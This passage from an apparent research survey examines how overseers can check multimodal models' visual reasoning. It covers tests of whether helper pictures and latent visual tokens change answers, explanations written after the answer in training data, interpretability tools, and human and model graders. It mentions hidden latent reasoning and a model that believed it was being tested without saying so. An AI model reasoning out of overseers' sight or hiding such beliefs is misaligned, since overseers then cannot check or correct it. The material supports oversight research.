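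*SelfThinker* (2026) reports three of these conditions on 1,092 visual-search questions. The trained model got 99.0 percent right with the original and a verified helper picture, 98.9 percent with the original alone, and 96.5 percent with the helper picture alone. As long as the wording of the questions doesn't give the answers away, the last result means that the helper pictures contained the evidence and the model could read it. They were therefore redundant, though a test that only removed them would have classed them as decoration. ThinkMorph got only 35.4 percent right with the helper picture alone.

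This test has two limits. First, a marked copy of a chart contains the whole chart, so a model that answers from the copy may be ignoring the marks. To check, the overseer would have to compare the model's answers from marked and unmarked copies. Second, a model that can use a picture when it has nothing else may not use it when the original is there too. To test that, the overseer can alter the picture so that it disagrees with the original, as *See2Think* does with corrupted drawings. If the answer follows the altered picture, the model is using it.

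Developers can also try to train models so that the pictures they generate aren't redundant. *How and What to Imagine?* (2026) describes a method that hides part of the original views, so that information has to reach the answer through the generated picture. Hiding half of one view worked best, with 40.0 percent accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of test. Hiding only 30 percent gave 32.6 percent accuracy. The researchers attribute this lower result to the model still being able to rely on the original views instead of the generated picture.

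Researchers disagree about how often intermediate pictures matter. Yang, Zhu and Huang removed the pictures from several models' reasoning, and *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) cites their experiments as evidence that extra pictures aren't always what improves performance. Training a model to reason with pictures may also improve its written reasoning or its use of the original image. But the paper warns against concluding that the pictures are never useful. In *VBVR-Pro* (2026), removing or corrupting an intermediate picture disrupted the steps that followed, and the pictures seemed to matter more than the text, which is nearly the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found.

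Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. The models in *VBVR-Pro* have to produce a final picture, and ThinkMorph's maze pictures record a path that isn't marked in the original. Both kinds of intermediate picture hold work that the model would otherwise have to redo, while a crop only enlarges something the model may already have seen. If this is right, an overseer should expect a picture to matter most when it contains the result of a step, and least when it repeats part of the input.

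### Explanations written after the answer

Models often write sentences that sound like reports of a discovery, such as "the top-down view reveals that the chair is behind the table". The way developers produce training examples is a reason to treat these sentences with caution.

In *ThinkMorph-SSL*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 180,490 examples of reasoning, most of them with pictures. For each example with pictures, they prepared the question, the correct answer and the helper pictures, such as a bird's-eye view of a room. They then gave all three to another model, which wrote the reasoning around the pictures.

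The instructions told the writer to present the pictures as its own. Before each one, it had to say what kind of view it would generate and why, although it already had the picture. It wasn't allowed to describe the pictures as "provided" or hint at the correct answer along the way. Some examples came with a note on which helper picture matched which input, which the writer was supposed to use but not mention. For examples without helper pictures, the instructions included the line "Let your conclusion emerge from your observations and spatial analysis."

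This is sensible because the trained model will have to generate its own pictures without knowing the answer, so it needs examples in that form. Gu and colleagues took many of the correct answers from measurements or existing labels, and ran further checks on the examples. The reasoning in the examples may well be valid and grounded, but it doesn't record how anyone found the answer, and the writer added the stated reason for making each picture afterwards.

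On a new question, the trained model has no answer to work back from, and it generates the picture before writing about it, so its reasoning isn't necessarily written after the fact. But it learned to write "the top-down view reveals" from examples whose writer already knew the answer and learned nothing from the view. An overseer should therefore give such phrases almost no weight as evidence that a picture decided the answer.

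The ban on early answers could also remove a useful warning sign, because ThinkMorph sometimes stated its answer before it drew anything. A model trained only on examples without early answers might reach its answer just as early but not write it down until the end. This is a guess, but an overseer could test it by interrupting the model before it draws and asking for its answer.

Gu and colleagues looked for evidence that their model uses its pictures. Before training, forcing the model to generate a picture lowered its accuracy on 500 spatial questions from 47.4 to 41.2 percent, and replacing that picture with a correct one raised accuracy only to 42.0 percent. After training, the model could choose whether to draw. On test questions where some attempts included a picture and others didn't, it was right in 31.3 percent of attempts with a picture and 18.5 percent of those without. Attempts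 whose pictures had serious defects ended in a wrong answer 68 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the rest.

You would expect those results if the pictures matter, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that higher accuracy with pictures can't show that the pictures caused it. The model may skip the picture on attempts that are already going wrong, and a confusing scene could lead to both a bad picture and a bad answer. One of their examples is more suggestive. The model drew a panorama that left out a desk and duplicated a sofa, then gave a wrong direction. To find out whether the panorama caused the mistake, an overseer could keep the text before it, replace the panorama with a correct one and see whether the answer changes.

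## Visual reasoning in internal states that cannot be viewed

When a model draws a room and leaves out a desk, an overseer can see that the desk is missing. A model that uses latent visual tokens produces a short series of internal vectors instead of a drawing, each a list of a few thousand numbers. Developers hope these tokens can hold visual detail that is hard to put into words, without the delays and limited options of external tools. An overseer needs to know whether the tokens affect the answer, because if they do, part of the reasoning is hidden.

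### How Monet makes its tokens

In *Monet*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason this way. A model normally turns the vector from its last layer into a probability for each possible next word, picks a word, and takes that word as its next input. Monet does this until it writes a marker that opens a latent block. It then feeds the last-layer vector back in as the next input, without picking a word. After a fixed number of these steps (between 8 and 16 in the tests), the program inserts a closing marker and Monet goes back to writing words.

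On the tent chart, the model might write "I need to check July's bar", then produce ten vectors, then write "It reaches 60." The overseer can compare the 60 with the chart, but has no cropped image showing which bar the model examined.

Latent blocks also weaken one reason for trusting a chain of thought, which is that long serial reasoning has to pass through the text. The model can do ten steps of serial computation in a latent block without writing any text.

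Wang and colleagues trained Monet on questions that came with helper pictures, nearly all of them crops or copies with a box drawn on them. They kept questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong from the original picture and that a larger model got right from the helper pictures alone. Training had four stages:

1. The model learns to reason with the helper pictures in view.
2. A teacher copy of the model sees the helper picture. In a student copy, only the latent tokens have access to it, so later words can get its content only through the tokens. Training adjusts the tokens until the student's internal vectors for key observations, such as "the sign is red", resemble the teacher's.
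3. The model learns to produce similar tokens without the helper picture, which won't exist when a user asks a question.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers in the required format.

The second stage measures resemblance as 1 − cos(*t*, *s*), where *t* and *s* are the teacher's and student's vectors, and adds this up over all layers. The fourth stage needs a special method because reinforcement learning usually works by making the words in successful attempts more probable, and a latent vector has no probability. Wang and colleagues treat the vector from an attempt, h_old, as a random draw centred on the vector the model would produce now, h_new. They then use

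r = exp(−‖h_old − h_new‖² / 2σ²)

in place of the usual ratio of probabilities, where σ sets how quickly r falls as the vectors move apart. After a successful attempt, training pulls h_new towards h_old. The reward doesn't depend on what the vectors represent, and no stage requires that a person be able to interpret them.

Monet answered 83.3 percent of the V* Bench questions correctly, compared with 76.4 percent for the original model. But ordinary training on the same data, without latent tokens, reached 81.7 percent, so the tokens can account for only a small part of the gain. Wang and colleagues still concluded that the tokens help, because on benchmarks similar to the training data Monet did worst when it produced no latent tokens.

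### Replacing the tokens

Other researchers tested this by changing what the tokens contain, as the experiments in the previous section changed crops and drawings. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced each of Monet's tokens with the same vector on every question. Accuracy went from 82.7 to 83.3 percent on V* Bench, from 71.1 to 70.1 on HR-Bench 4K and from 46.9 to 46.2 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a set of questions about real-world images.

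They also tested Mirage, the latent-token model from *Machine Mental Imagery*, which is unrelated to the *Mirage* study of missing pictures. On path-planning problems with obstacles, replacing its tokens with random noise lowered accuracy only from 77.0 to 76.2 percent. Setting them all close to zero lowered it to 35.5 percent, but the model had begun to repeat itself. As with the random crops that disrupted Mini-o3, a strange input can cause a model to fail even if it replaces no useful evidence.

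Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, ran similar tests on four systems. These are the percentages of correct answers on VisCoT, the main source of training data for three of them:

| Tokens the model received | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 62 | 73 | 83 | 83 |
| Made from an unrelated picture | 64 | 73 | 82 | 81 |
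| Random noise | 61 | 74 | 82 | 82 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 82 | 85 |
| None | 60 | 78 | 82 | 83 |
| Ideal, made from the correct helper picture | 63 | 77 | 83 | 86 |

Some replacements lowered scores more in other cases. Removing the tokens lowered ILVR's score on V* Bench from 63 to 46 percent, and replacing them with zeros lowered the score of an earlier version of Monet on VisCoT from 76 to 41. But with tokens from an unrelated picture, ILVR scored 61 on V* Bench and the earlier Monet scored 75 on VisCoT. A model that does as well with tokens that contain nothing about the question didn't need the contents of its own tokens. Across VisCoT, V* Bench and BLINK, another perception benchmark, no model did significantly better with its own tokens than with every replacement.

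Li and colleagues also compared the tokens across 100 questions from five benchmarks and found that tokens at the same position were nearly identical, even for different kinds of task. Small differences between long vectors can still carry information, so Li and colleagues also wrote 30 new questions about the parts of pictures that Monet's tokens were supposed to describe. Monet got 77 percent right when given the original pictures, but with only the tokens it did worse than a model guessing from the text.

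### Why better tokens barely help

The last row of the table rules out the explanation that the models would use good tokens if they could produce them. Ideal tokens raised Monet's score by 3 points and LVR's by 4, but LVR scored even higher with no tokens. Viveiros and colleagues blame the training data, where most helper pictures are crops of an original that the models still have access to, so they can learn to answer without the tokens.

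To test this, they retrained LanteRn with the relevant part of each original picture covered up. The retrained model got 75 percent right with ideal tokens, but only 59 to 61 percent with uninformative ones. It had learned to use the tokens when they held information it couldn't get elsewhere.

They then tried a more natural task with shapes like Tetris pieces. The model sees a shape before and after a rotation, and has to choose which of four pictures shows a different shape rotated the same way. The helper picture shows the correct rotation. These are the results after training on this task:

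| Tokens the model received | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Ideal | 86 |
| Its own | 33 |
| From another problem's helper picture | 30 |
| Random noise | 26 |
| Zeros | 25 |

Guessing would give 25 percent. So the model could use a rotated shape supplied to it in tokens, but could hardly produce one itself. A model trained with meaningless placeholders instead of tokens got 34 percent, about the same as LanteRn with its own tokens. Part of the trouble seems to be that errors build up, because each latent token is an input to the next. When the researchers supplied LVR with the first few ideal tokens on VisCoT, its later tokens came closer to the ideal ones.

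Li and colleagues instead put the visual steps into words. They had a model describe what each of Monet's helper pictures showed, filtered the examples for quality, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the resulting text. Their model, CapImagine, scored 85.9 percent on V* Bench, compared with 79.6 percent for Monet when they trained it on the same filtered examples. CapImagine ran at about the same speed as Monet. Its advantage is less certain on MME-RealWorld-Lite, where it scored 54.8 percent. Li and colleagues measured 46.9 percent for Monet, but Monet's developers had reported 55.5 percent.

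When another model rewrote CapImagine's descriptions to support a wrong conclusion, CapImagine's accuracy on V* Bench fell to 22.5 percent. The descriptions can therefore change the answer, and an overseer can read them and check them against the picture. Comparing this drop with the result for Monet's shared vector would be unfair, because the vector didn't support any answer.

### The markers around the tokens

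If the contents of the tokens barely matter, another part of the latent block may explain why models sometimes do better with one. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the contents from the effects of the block's opening and closing markers, position and length. They tested Monet, ILVR and their own model, MVH, which they designed to give the contents a better chance of mattering. MVH's tokens varied much more from one picture to another.

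Even so, replacing the contents changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points in any of the six versions they tested. They then looked at questions that a model got right with the full latent block and wrong without one. In most versions of MVH and ILVR, the markers alone, with nothing between them, kept 78 to 100 percent of those answers correct.

When Guo and colleagues set the markers to zero, accuracy fell by 59 points in one version of MVH and by 65 in one version of ILVR, but by at most 2 in Monet and a later version of ILVR. On V* Bench, the two models with large drops kept opening new latent blocks in nearly every run. Before this change, all of these models had scored between 80 and 83 percent on V* Bench, so an overseer can't tell from accuracy how a model uses its latent block.

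A marker might work as a cue to look more carefully. In MVH and ILVR, attention to the picture was more concentrated during the latent block than during the answer. But imposing that pattern of attention on the model did not help more reliably than concentrating its attention on a random place. These tests also don't rule out that the block helps by giving the model more time to compute.

Guo and colleagues also moved tokens from one question to another, including between different questions about the same picture. The model gave the answer to the question the tokens came from 5 to 13 percent of the time. The 25 percent guessing rate they compare this with is too high a baseline. A model that is right 80 percent of the time on questions with four options, and spreads its errors evenly, would pick any particular wrong option about 7 percent of the time anyway. The observed rates are close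 to that, so the tokens carried over little or nothing from the original question.

### Making the hidden state necessary

All these models can ignore their tokens because the original picture stays available. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, removed that option. Their system, CVRR, works as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-VL-7B processes the picture and question together through its first 21 layers. By then, the vectors for the words of the question contain much of what the model has taken from the picture.
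2. One layer then updates the question vectors repeatedly, rereading the same internal representation of the picture each time. Each update blends the old vectors with new ones: h_t = (1 − β)h_{t−1} + βh̃_t, where h̃_t is the layer's new output and β sets how much of it to use.
3. The system discards the picture and everything else computed from it, except the final question vectors.
4. The remaining layers produce the answer from those vectors and the text of the question.

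Park and colleagues also retrained six existing latent-token methods with the same restriction. The table gives percentages of correct answers. MMVP shows pairs of similar pictures, and a model has to answer correctly for both:

| Benchmark | Original model | CVRR | Best other latent method under the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 79.6 | 81.2 | 39.8 |
| MMVP pairs | 47.3 | 52.7 | 2.7 |
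| BLINK | 55.0 | 55.2 | 38.8 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 50.8 | 46.7 | 33.1 |

The other methods did about as badly on V* Bench as a model given no picture, which suggests that their tokens never held enough information to answer the questions. CVRR kept most of the original model's ability, and its hidden state clearly determines the answer. When Park and colleagues replaced that state with one from a different problem, accuracy on V* Bench fell from 81.2 to 14.0 percent.

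They also swapped states between MMVP pictures that shared a question but had different answers. Accuracy fell from 73.3 to 26.7 percent. The two figures add up to 100 because the model now answers for the other picture, so it is wrong about as often as it used to be right. The design guarantees this, because the last layers get information about the picture only through these states.

The repeated updates help the model answer correctly. A retrained version that did not reread the picture got only 18.0 percent of MMVP pairs right, and a version with no updates at all got 22.7 percent. The parts of the picture that affected the answer also changed from one update to the next.

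The latent tokens in Monet or LVR do little of the reasoning, so an overseer can check the written steps and mostly disregard the latent block. CVRR shows that developers can make a hidden state matter, but then the decisive visual work happens where nobody can read it. Viveiros and colleagues recommend training on tasks such as mental rotation and folding so that models come to depend on their latent tokens. If that succeeds, the tokens will become both more useful and harder to oversee.

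An overseer with access to the model can test whether its answers depend on the tokens by replacing them. They can also block parts of the picture during each update, as Park and colleagues did. On the tent chart, this might reveal that July's bar mattered in the second update, but it wouldn't reveal whether the model had read the bar as 60 or 65.

### Reading internal activity as text

To find that out, the overseer would have to translate the hidden state into something readable. Researchers at Anthropic are developing tools that do this for language models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that these tools are becoming more urgent because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought.

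One such tool consists of two language models. The first turns an internal vector into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description must preserve information about the vector. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used this method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this, and they supported these findings with independent methods.

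However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. If the vectors for "July is 60" and "July is 65" are almost the same, a description with the wrong number would still allow nearly perfect rebuilding of the vector, and the overseer would read a false report of what the model saw.

A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe preliminary work on an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. From such a list, an overseer might learn that the model was considering July, but checking a chart reading also requires knowing whether the model matched the right number to the right bar.

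Lindsey writes of the need to improve and evaluate tools that inspect internal activity, as well as deploy them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand well how effective they are or where they fail. Latent visual tokens could be especially hard to inspect, because developers want them to hold detail that is hard to put into words.

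The Tetris task would be a good test for a translation tool, because the researchers know which rotated shape the ideal tokens contain. The tool should describe that shape, and its description should change when the shape does. It should not produce a detailed description of the picture from random noise. If it does, it is making the description up, as models do when they describe pictures they were never given. Even a correct description wouldn't prove that the model used what it describes. To test that, the overseer would have to replace the tokens with ones for a different rotation and check whether the answer changes to match.

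## How people misread diagrams and charts when they check them

Many checks on a model's visual reasoning end with a person looking at a picture, perhaps to compare a bar's height with the number the model wrote down, or to decide whether a circle in a diagram has to be where the model drew it. People misread pictures too. Some mistakes vary from reader to reader, so a second reader may well catch them. Others are so common that a second reader will probably make them as well.

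### Reading values from bars, slices and bubbles

Two statisticians at AT&T Bell Laboratories ran the best-known experiments on how accurately people read charts. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, divided chart reading into ten basic tasks and ranked them from most to least accurate, with some ties:

| Rank | What the reader judges | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position on a common scale | Bars standing on the same baseline |
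| 2 | Position on separate, identical scales | Charts side by side |
| 3 | Length, direction, angle | Upper segments of stacked bars, pie slices |
| 4 | Area | Bubbles |
| 5 | Volume, curvature | Pictures of solid objects |
| 6 | Shading, colour saturation | Shaded maps |

The ranking was a hypothesis, and their experiments tested only position, length and angle. They analysed the answers of 51 people in each of two experiments. In the first, each person saw 50 bar charts with two bars or segments marked, and estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger. In some charts both marked parts stood on the baseline, while in others they were segments higher up in stacked bars, so people had to compare lengths. The second experiment showed the same sets of five numbers as bar charts and as pie charts.

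Cleveland and McGill scored each answer as log₂(|judged percent − true percent| + 1/8), where the 1/8 keeps a perfect answer from producing the logarithm of zero. Converted back into percentage points, their averages give these typical errors:

| Experiment | What people compared | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Bars or segments on the baseline | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| First | Segments higher up in stacked bars | 5.0 to 6.5 |
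| Second | Bars on the baseline | 1.9 |
| Second | Pie slices | 3.9 |

About 5 percent of the answers in each experiment were off by roughly 16 points or more, and most of those were judgements of length or angle. But people hardly ever misjudged which bar or segment was smaller. They did so only four times in the whole first experiment. People with technical jobs were no more accurate than the others.

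In the tent chart, June's 35 is 58 percent of July's 60. If a model misreads June as 30, the ratio becomes 50 percent. That 8-point error is more than twice people's typical error for bars on a baseline, so a person who compares the two bars will probably notice it. If June and July were upper segments of stacked bars, the model's error would be much closer to the person's own typical error. These typical errors come from quick judgements by people who were told not to measure anything, so an overseer who takes time and uses a ruler should do better.

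Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the first experiment with paid online workers, 50 for each chart. The ranking was the same, and although people judged lengths more accurately than in 1984, they still judged them less accurately than positions. Heer and Bostock also tested pie slices and circles in the same format. Slices were about as hard to judge as lengths, and circles were harder. In a follow-up with 24 people per chart, rectangles were as hard to compare as circles, and two squares were the hardest pair. One explanation is that people compare the sides of rectangles instead of their areas, which causes the largest errors with squares. *An experiment in graphical perception* tested six kinds of judgement directly and also ranked area last.

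People tend to underestimate how much larger one area is than another. Psychologists often model perceived size as *k*·*a*^α, where *a* is the true size. Cleveland and McGill note that α is usually close to 1 for length and smaller for area. If α were 0.8, a bubble with four times the area of another would look only about three times as big. A checker judging by eye would then reject a model's correct answer of "four times" and accept an incorrect "three times".

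Redrawing a chart can make a comparison easier. According to Weber's law, people notice a difference between two lengths when it is a large enough fraction of those lengths. Bars 95 and 97 millimetres tall differ by about 2 percent, which is hard to see unless they are side by side on one baseline. Cleveland and McGill suggest drawing a frame of the same size around each bar. If the frames are 100 millimetres tall, the empty parts are 5 and 3 millimetres, and that difference is easy to see.

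### Taking an average for a limit

A person can read a bar's height correctly and still misunderstand what it represents. The bars in the tent chart show totals, but many bars in scientific papers and textbooks show averages. If the average test score in a group is 60, some people probably scored above 60, so their scores lie above the top of the bar. A reader who thinks all the scores lie inside the bar has made what psychologists call the bar-tip limit error.

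To find out how common the bar-tip limit error is, Wilmer and Kerns (2025), in *The Uniformity Fallacy*, showed each participant four bar graphs of averages from introductory psychology textbooks. Participants copied each graph and added 20 dots per bar to show the values that might have produced the average. The team counted an error when at most a fifth of the dots lay beyond the bar's tip. They collected 520 usable drawings from 134 people.

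The error appeared in 27 percent of the drawings, compared with about one in five in an earlier study by the same researchers. Another 24 percent avoided it but showed the uniformity fallacy of the title, with dots spread evenly over their range as if extreme scores were as common as middling ones. The fallacy appeared in 35 percent of the drawings when those with both errors are included. People who had taken statistics courses were almost as prone to it as those who hadn't, and people who were more confident about where they had put their dots tended to spread them more evenly.

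Suppose a model is given a bar graph of average scores and outputs, "No patient in this group scored above 60." The graph doesn't support that claim, but a quarter of checkers might accept it.

Some people misread bar graphs of averages even after being told what the bars show. Wang, Kerns and colleagues (2025), in *The Paradox of Certainty*, tested 221 students, after excluding 41 who couldn't calculate a simple average. The instructions explained that the top edge of each bar marked the average fitness score for an exercise programme. The students then dragged a marker to the average. The correct position was the top of the bar, but 33 percent made errors in the first trials and 36 percent did in later ones. The most common mistake was to put the marker near the middle of the bar. Someone who does this with bars at 60 and 40 would place the averages at about 30 and 20, halving the difference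 between them.

The same students did better when the graph showed individual scores as a cloud of dots and didn't mark the average. With lopsided data, their estimates drifted towards the median, but this caused less error overall than bars did. People were less accurate with dots and bars together than with dots alone. The best remedy for an overseer is therefore to plot the individual values, if they are available.

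*Estimating Bar Graph Averages* reports experiments in which explicit instruction reduced the same bias, but highlighting the edge of the bar or adding confidence intervals made no difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict the students' results, because instruction can help many people and still leave a third of those instructed making errors.

### Axes that don't start at zero

Designers sometimes start a chart's vertical axis above zero, which makes small differences easier to see. If the axis of the tent chart started at 25, June's bar would be 10 units tall and July's would be 35. The numbers on the axis would all be correct, but July's bar would be 3.5 times as tall as June's, although the shop sold only 1.7 times as many tents in July.

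*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies in which 83.5 percent of participants saw differences as larger when the graph's axis was cut. The effect persisted after the researchers taught people about it, and graph literacy scores didn't predict who would be misled. PhD students were susceptible too. Those in quantitative fields were slightly more resistant than those in the humanities, but only when there was no warning.

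Marking the cut on the chart doesn't solve the problem either. In *Truncating the Y-Axis*, Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019) tried designs that alert viewers to a cut axis, but the differences still looked exaggerated. They also give examples where cutting the axis is the right choice, so an overseer can't treat every cut axis as a fault.

How much harm a cut axis does depends on the question. Long and Kay (2024) found that cutting the axis doesn't impair judgements of absolute differences but can impair judgements of relative growth. With the tent chart, a checker should be able to confirm that 25 more tents were sold in July than in June, wherever the axis starts. The claim "Sales grew by 71 percent" is riskier to check, because the bar heights are no longer proportional to sales.

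The effect of a cut axis also seems to depend on the type of chart. *Misleading graphs in context* tested line graphs on a representative sample of Americans. The story accompanying a graph affected people's decisions more than the axis did. The cut axis shifted their estimates of percentages, but mainly among people with low graph literacy, a pattern Yang and colleagues didn't find with bars. A plausible reason for the difference is that readers compare the whole lengths of bars, which are meaningful only if the bars start at zero, while a line has no such length to compare. But the two sets of experiments also asked different questions, so this is only a guess.

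Warnings alone do little to protect readers from misleading charts, and showing a corrected chart works better. *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts* (Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of correcting a bar chart with a manipulated axis. All four helped, and showing an accurate version of the chart helped most. In a survey of 130 vocational students, *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* found that corrections also reduced how much new graphs of the same type misled the students.

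That learning may not carry over to other kinds of misleading graphs. In a separate part of the study, ten students talked aloud while reading graphs. *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* reports that after a correction, many more of them spotted a cut axis and called it misleading. But none of them mentioned a distorting 3D effect, and they often didn't recognise charts made of pictures as charts.

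An overseer who has a table of the values can redraw a chart in a few seconds with an axis that starts at zero. When the values came from the model's reading of the original chart, the overseer has to compare them with that chart first. If the model misread June as 30, for example, the new chart will have a correct axis but a wrong bar, and it will look more trustworthy than the original.

### Where logic diagrams help people, and where they don't

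Charts are evidence about quantities. When a diagram is evidence that a conclusion follows, a checker can fail in another way, by accepting an invalid argument. People do this a lot with plain sentences. Sato and Mineshima (2012), in *The Efficacy of Diagrams in Syllogistic Reasoning*, compared groups who solved 31 syllogisms, arguments with two premises such as "All B are A; all C are B". They chose from four possible conclusions and "none of them", so guessing would give 20 percent. Every group saw the premises as sentences, and three groups also saw a diagram for each premise:

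| Help with the premises | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Venn diagrams | 66.5 |
| Linear diagrams (lines instead of circles) | 80.7 |
| Euler diagrams | 85.2 |

The participants had no training in logic, and the researchers taught them what the diagrams meant but not how to combine them. The group with linear diagrams started with only 33 students. For the main analysis, the researchers excluded five who hadn't followed the instructions and seven who had failed a test on the meaning of the diagrams. The results were similar with those seven included.

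Sato and Mineshima think Euler and linear diagrams work well because they show inclusion and exclusion directly. A person who combines two of them can read the conclusion directly off the result. But to combine two Venn diagrams, the person has to know the convention for adding a third circle and carrying the shading over. This makes oversight awkward, because Venn diagrams have better rules for a program to check, while Euler diagrams are more helpful to an untrained person.

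Sato and Mineshima used a modern version of Euler diagrams that avoids problems with the original. They mention an earlier experiment in which traditional Euler circles did some harm, so diagrams don't always help. Even with the best diagrams, about 15 percent of the answers were wrong.

Some errors come from features that carry no meaning. In *Visual bias of diagram in logical reasoning*, people solved syllogisms by moving fixed-size circles in Euler diagrams. A circle's size is irrelevant to the logic, but it sometimes leads people to reason wrongly. For example, a premise may require circle B to go inside circle A when B is bigger. A model that generates a diagram also has to choose sizes, and an overseer could mistakenly treat them as meaningful.

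People also find it hard to see when no conclusion follows from the premises. Sato, Wajima and Ueda, in *Strategy analysis of non-consequence inference with Euler diagrams*, discuss the premises "All B are A" and "No C are B". C has to be outside B, but it can be inside A, outside A or partly inside. They propose that people recognise such cases by considering the possible diagrams. Someone who draws only the version with C outside A will wrongly conclude that no C are A, which is the overspecificity that troubled Euler. A checker who looks at a model's single diagram risks the same mistake unless they try to draw another that fits the premises.

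### A missing case that experts overlooked

Experts face that danger too. In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that it had a flaw.

Kempe knew that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. His plan was to set such a region aside, colour the rest of the map, and then put the region back. The hard case is a region X whose five neighbours already use all four colours. Going around X, say they are A (red), B (blue), C (red), D (green) and E (yellow). Kempe's argument goes like this:

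1. Start at B and follow every blue or green region you can reach without leaving those two colours. If this chain doesn't reach D, swap blue and green throughout it. B becomes green, no neighbour of X is blue any more, and X can be blue.
2. Do the same with blue and yellow, from B towards E. If that chain doesn't reach E, swapping also makes blue available.
3. If both chains do reach, they act as walls. The blue-green wall from B to D separates C from E, so you can swap red and yellow starting at C without affecting E. C becomes yellow.
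4. The blue-yellow wall from B to E separates A from D, so you can swap red and green starting at A without affecting D. A becomes green.
5. No neighbour of X is red any more, so X can be red.

If you sketch this, you will probably draw two walls that start at B and never meet again, and every step works in that picture. But both walls contain blue regions, so they can cross at another blue region. Part of the blue-yellow wall is then on C's side of the blue-green wall, and the swap in step 3 can turn some of the yellow regions in that part red, which opens a gap in the blue-yellow wall. A chain of red and green regions from A may now run through the gap to D, and the swap in step 4 would turn D red.

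Heawood drew a map on which either swap works alone but the two together fail. This showed that the method was flawed but didn't disprove the theorem, since four colours are enough for that map too. Heawood kept enough of the argument to prove that five colours always suffice. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken first proved the full theorem in 1976, with the help of a computer.

Like the false proof that all triangles are isosceles, Kempe's argument looks right in the figure that comes to mind first. Drawing the figure accurately exposes the error in the isosceles proof, but an accurate drawing of two walls that don't cross wouldn't have shown Kempe's readers the case where they do, however closely they studied it.

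### Checking a model's own pictures

The chart and syllogism experiments used material that researchers had prepared or taken from textbooks, not pictures that a multimodal model had made while reasoning, so the error rates may not carry over to those pictures. A model's drawing could be easier to check if it contains simple bars on a baseline, or harder if it contains an unmentioned change, such as a door that moved when the model added a sofa. People reading a textbook chart also have no reason to suspect that a bar is in the wrong place.

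When AI researchers had people check their data, annotators disagreed about mismatched pictures and experts approved false translations of geometry problems, which suggests that some of this checking is hard even for careful people.

A second checker helps much more with some errors than with others. If 27 percent of readers mistake the top of a bar for the limit of the data (the bar-tip error), two readers working separately will both do so only about 7 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, at least one of them can object. But if 83.5 percent of readers are susceptible to a truncated axis, two readers will both be susceptible about 70 percent of the time, so it makes more sense to redraw the chart than to get a second opinion. Asking the same person again doesn't help much with either error. In Wilmer and Kerns's study, people who made the bar-tip error on one graph tended to make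 it on the others.

When a diagram is supposed to prove something general, it would be better to give the second checker only the premises and ask for a figure in which they are true and the conclusion is false. If both checkers follow the model's steps on its figure, they may both miss a case the figure leaves out, as Kempe's readers did for eleven years.

The same idea works for charts. A person who has just read the model's "June: 30" may look at the bar and see 30. If they write down their own reading before seeing the model's, they can notice when the two differ.

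## Using models to grade visual reasoning steps

Models write more chains of thought than people can read, so developers often have another model check them. A process reward model is a model trained or prompted to score each step of another model's reasoning. For each step, it receives the question, the original image and the reasoning so far, including any crops or drawings. It returns a label such as "correct" or "incorrect", or a probability that the step is correct.

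Developers use these scores to choose the best of several chains generated for a question, to pick the next step while the model is still reasoning, or as a reward in training.

A grader needs labelled steps to learn from, and human labels are expensive, so developers often have a model finish the chain many times from a given step and count how often it gets the right answer. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TIM-PRM*, point out that this count measures the chance of success, not whether the step is correct. In the tent chart, misreading July's 60 as 65 still leads to the right answer, so that step would get a high score. On a hard problem, a good first step would get a low score because most attempts fail later.

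Kuang and colleagues examined errors by VisualPRM, a 2025 grader trained on labels of this kind. Of 57 steps it graded wrongly, 20 contained a misreading of the picture that it missed, and 19 were acceptable first steps that it marked down.

### Seven kinds of error

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *What, Whether and How?*, built ThinkWithImages-PRMBench, a benchmark that tests graders on reasoning chains containing cropped images. They analysed 7,558 chains from four small models that crop and zoom, and sorted the errors into seven types. Annotators then labelled every step in 1,206 chains, which cover 16 subcategories of visual question. Of the 12,714 steps, 53 percent are correct, 41 percent wrong and 6 percent neutral.

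The table gives the percentage of each type of error that three of the better graders caught, and the percentage that people caught:

| Error | Meaning | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ovis2-34B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Misses an object that matters | 64 | 62 | 66 | 82 |
| Attribute | Finds the object but gets its colour, material, shape or state wrong | 53 | 62 | 56 | 85 |
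| Relationship | Gets a position, action or comparison wrong | 40 | 45 | 42 | 85 |
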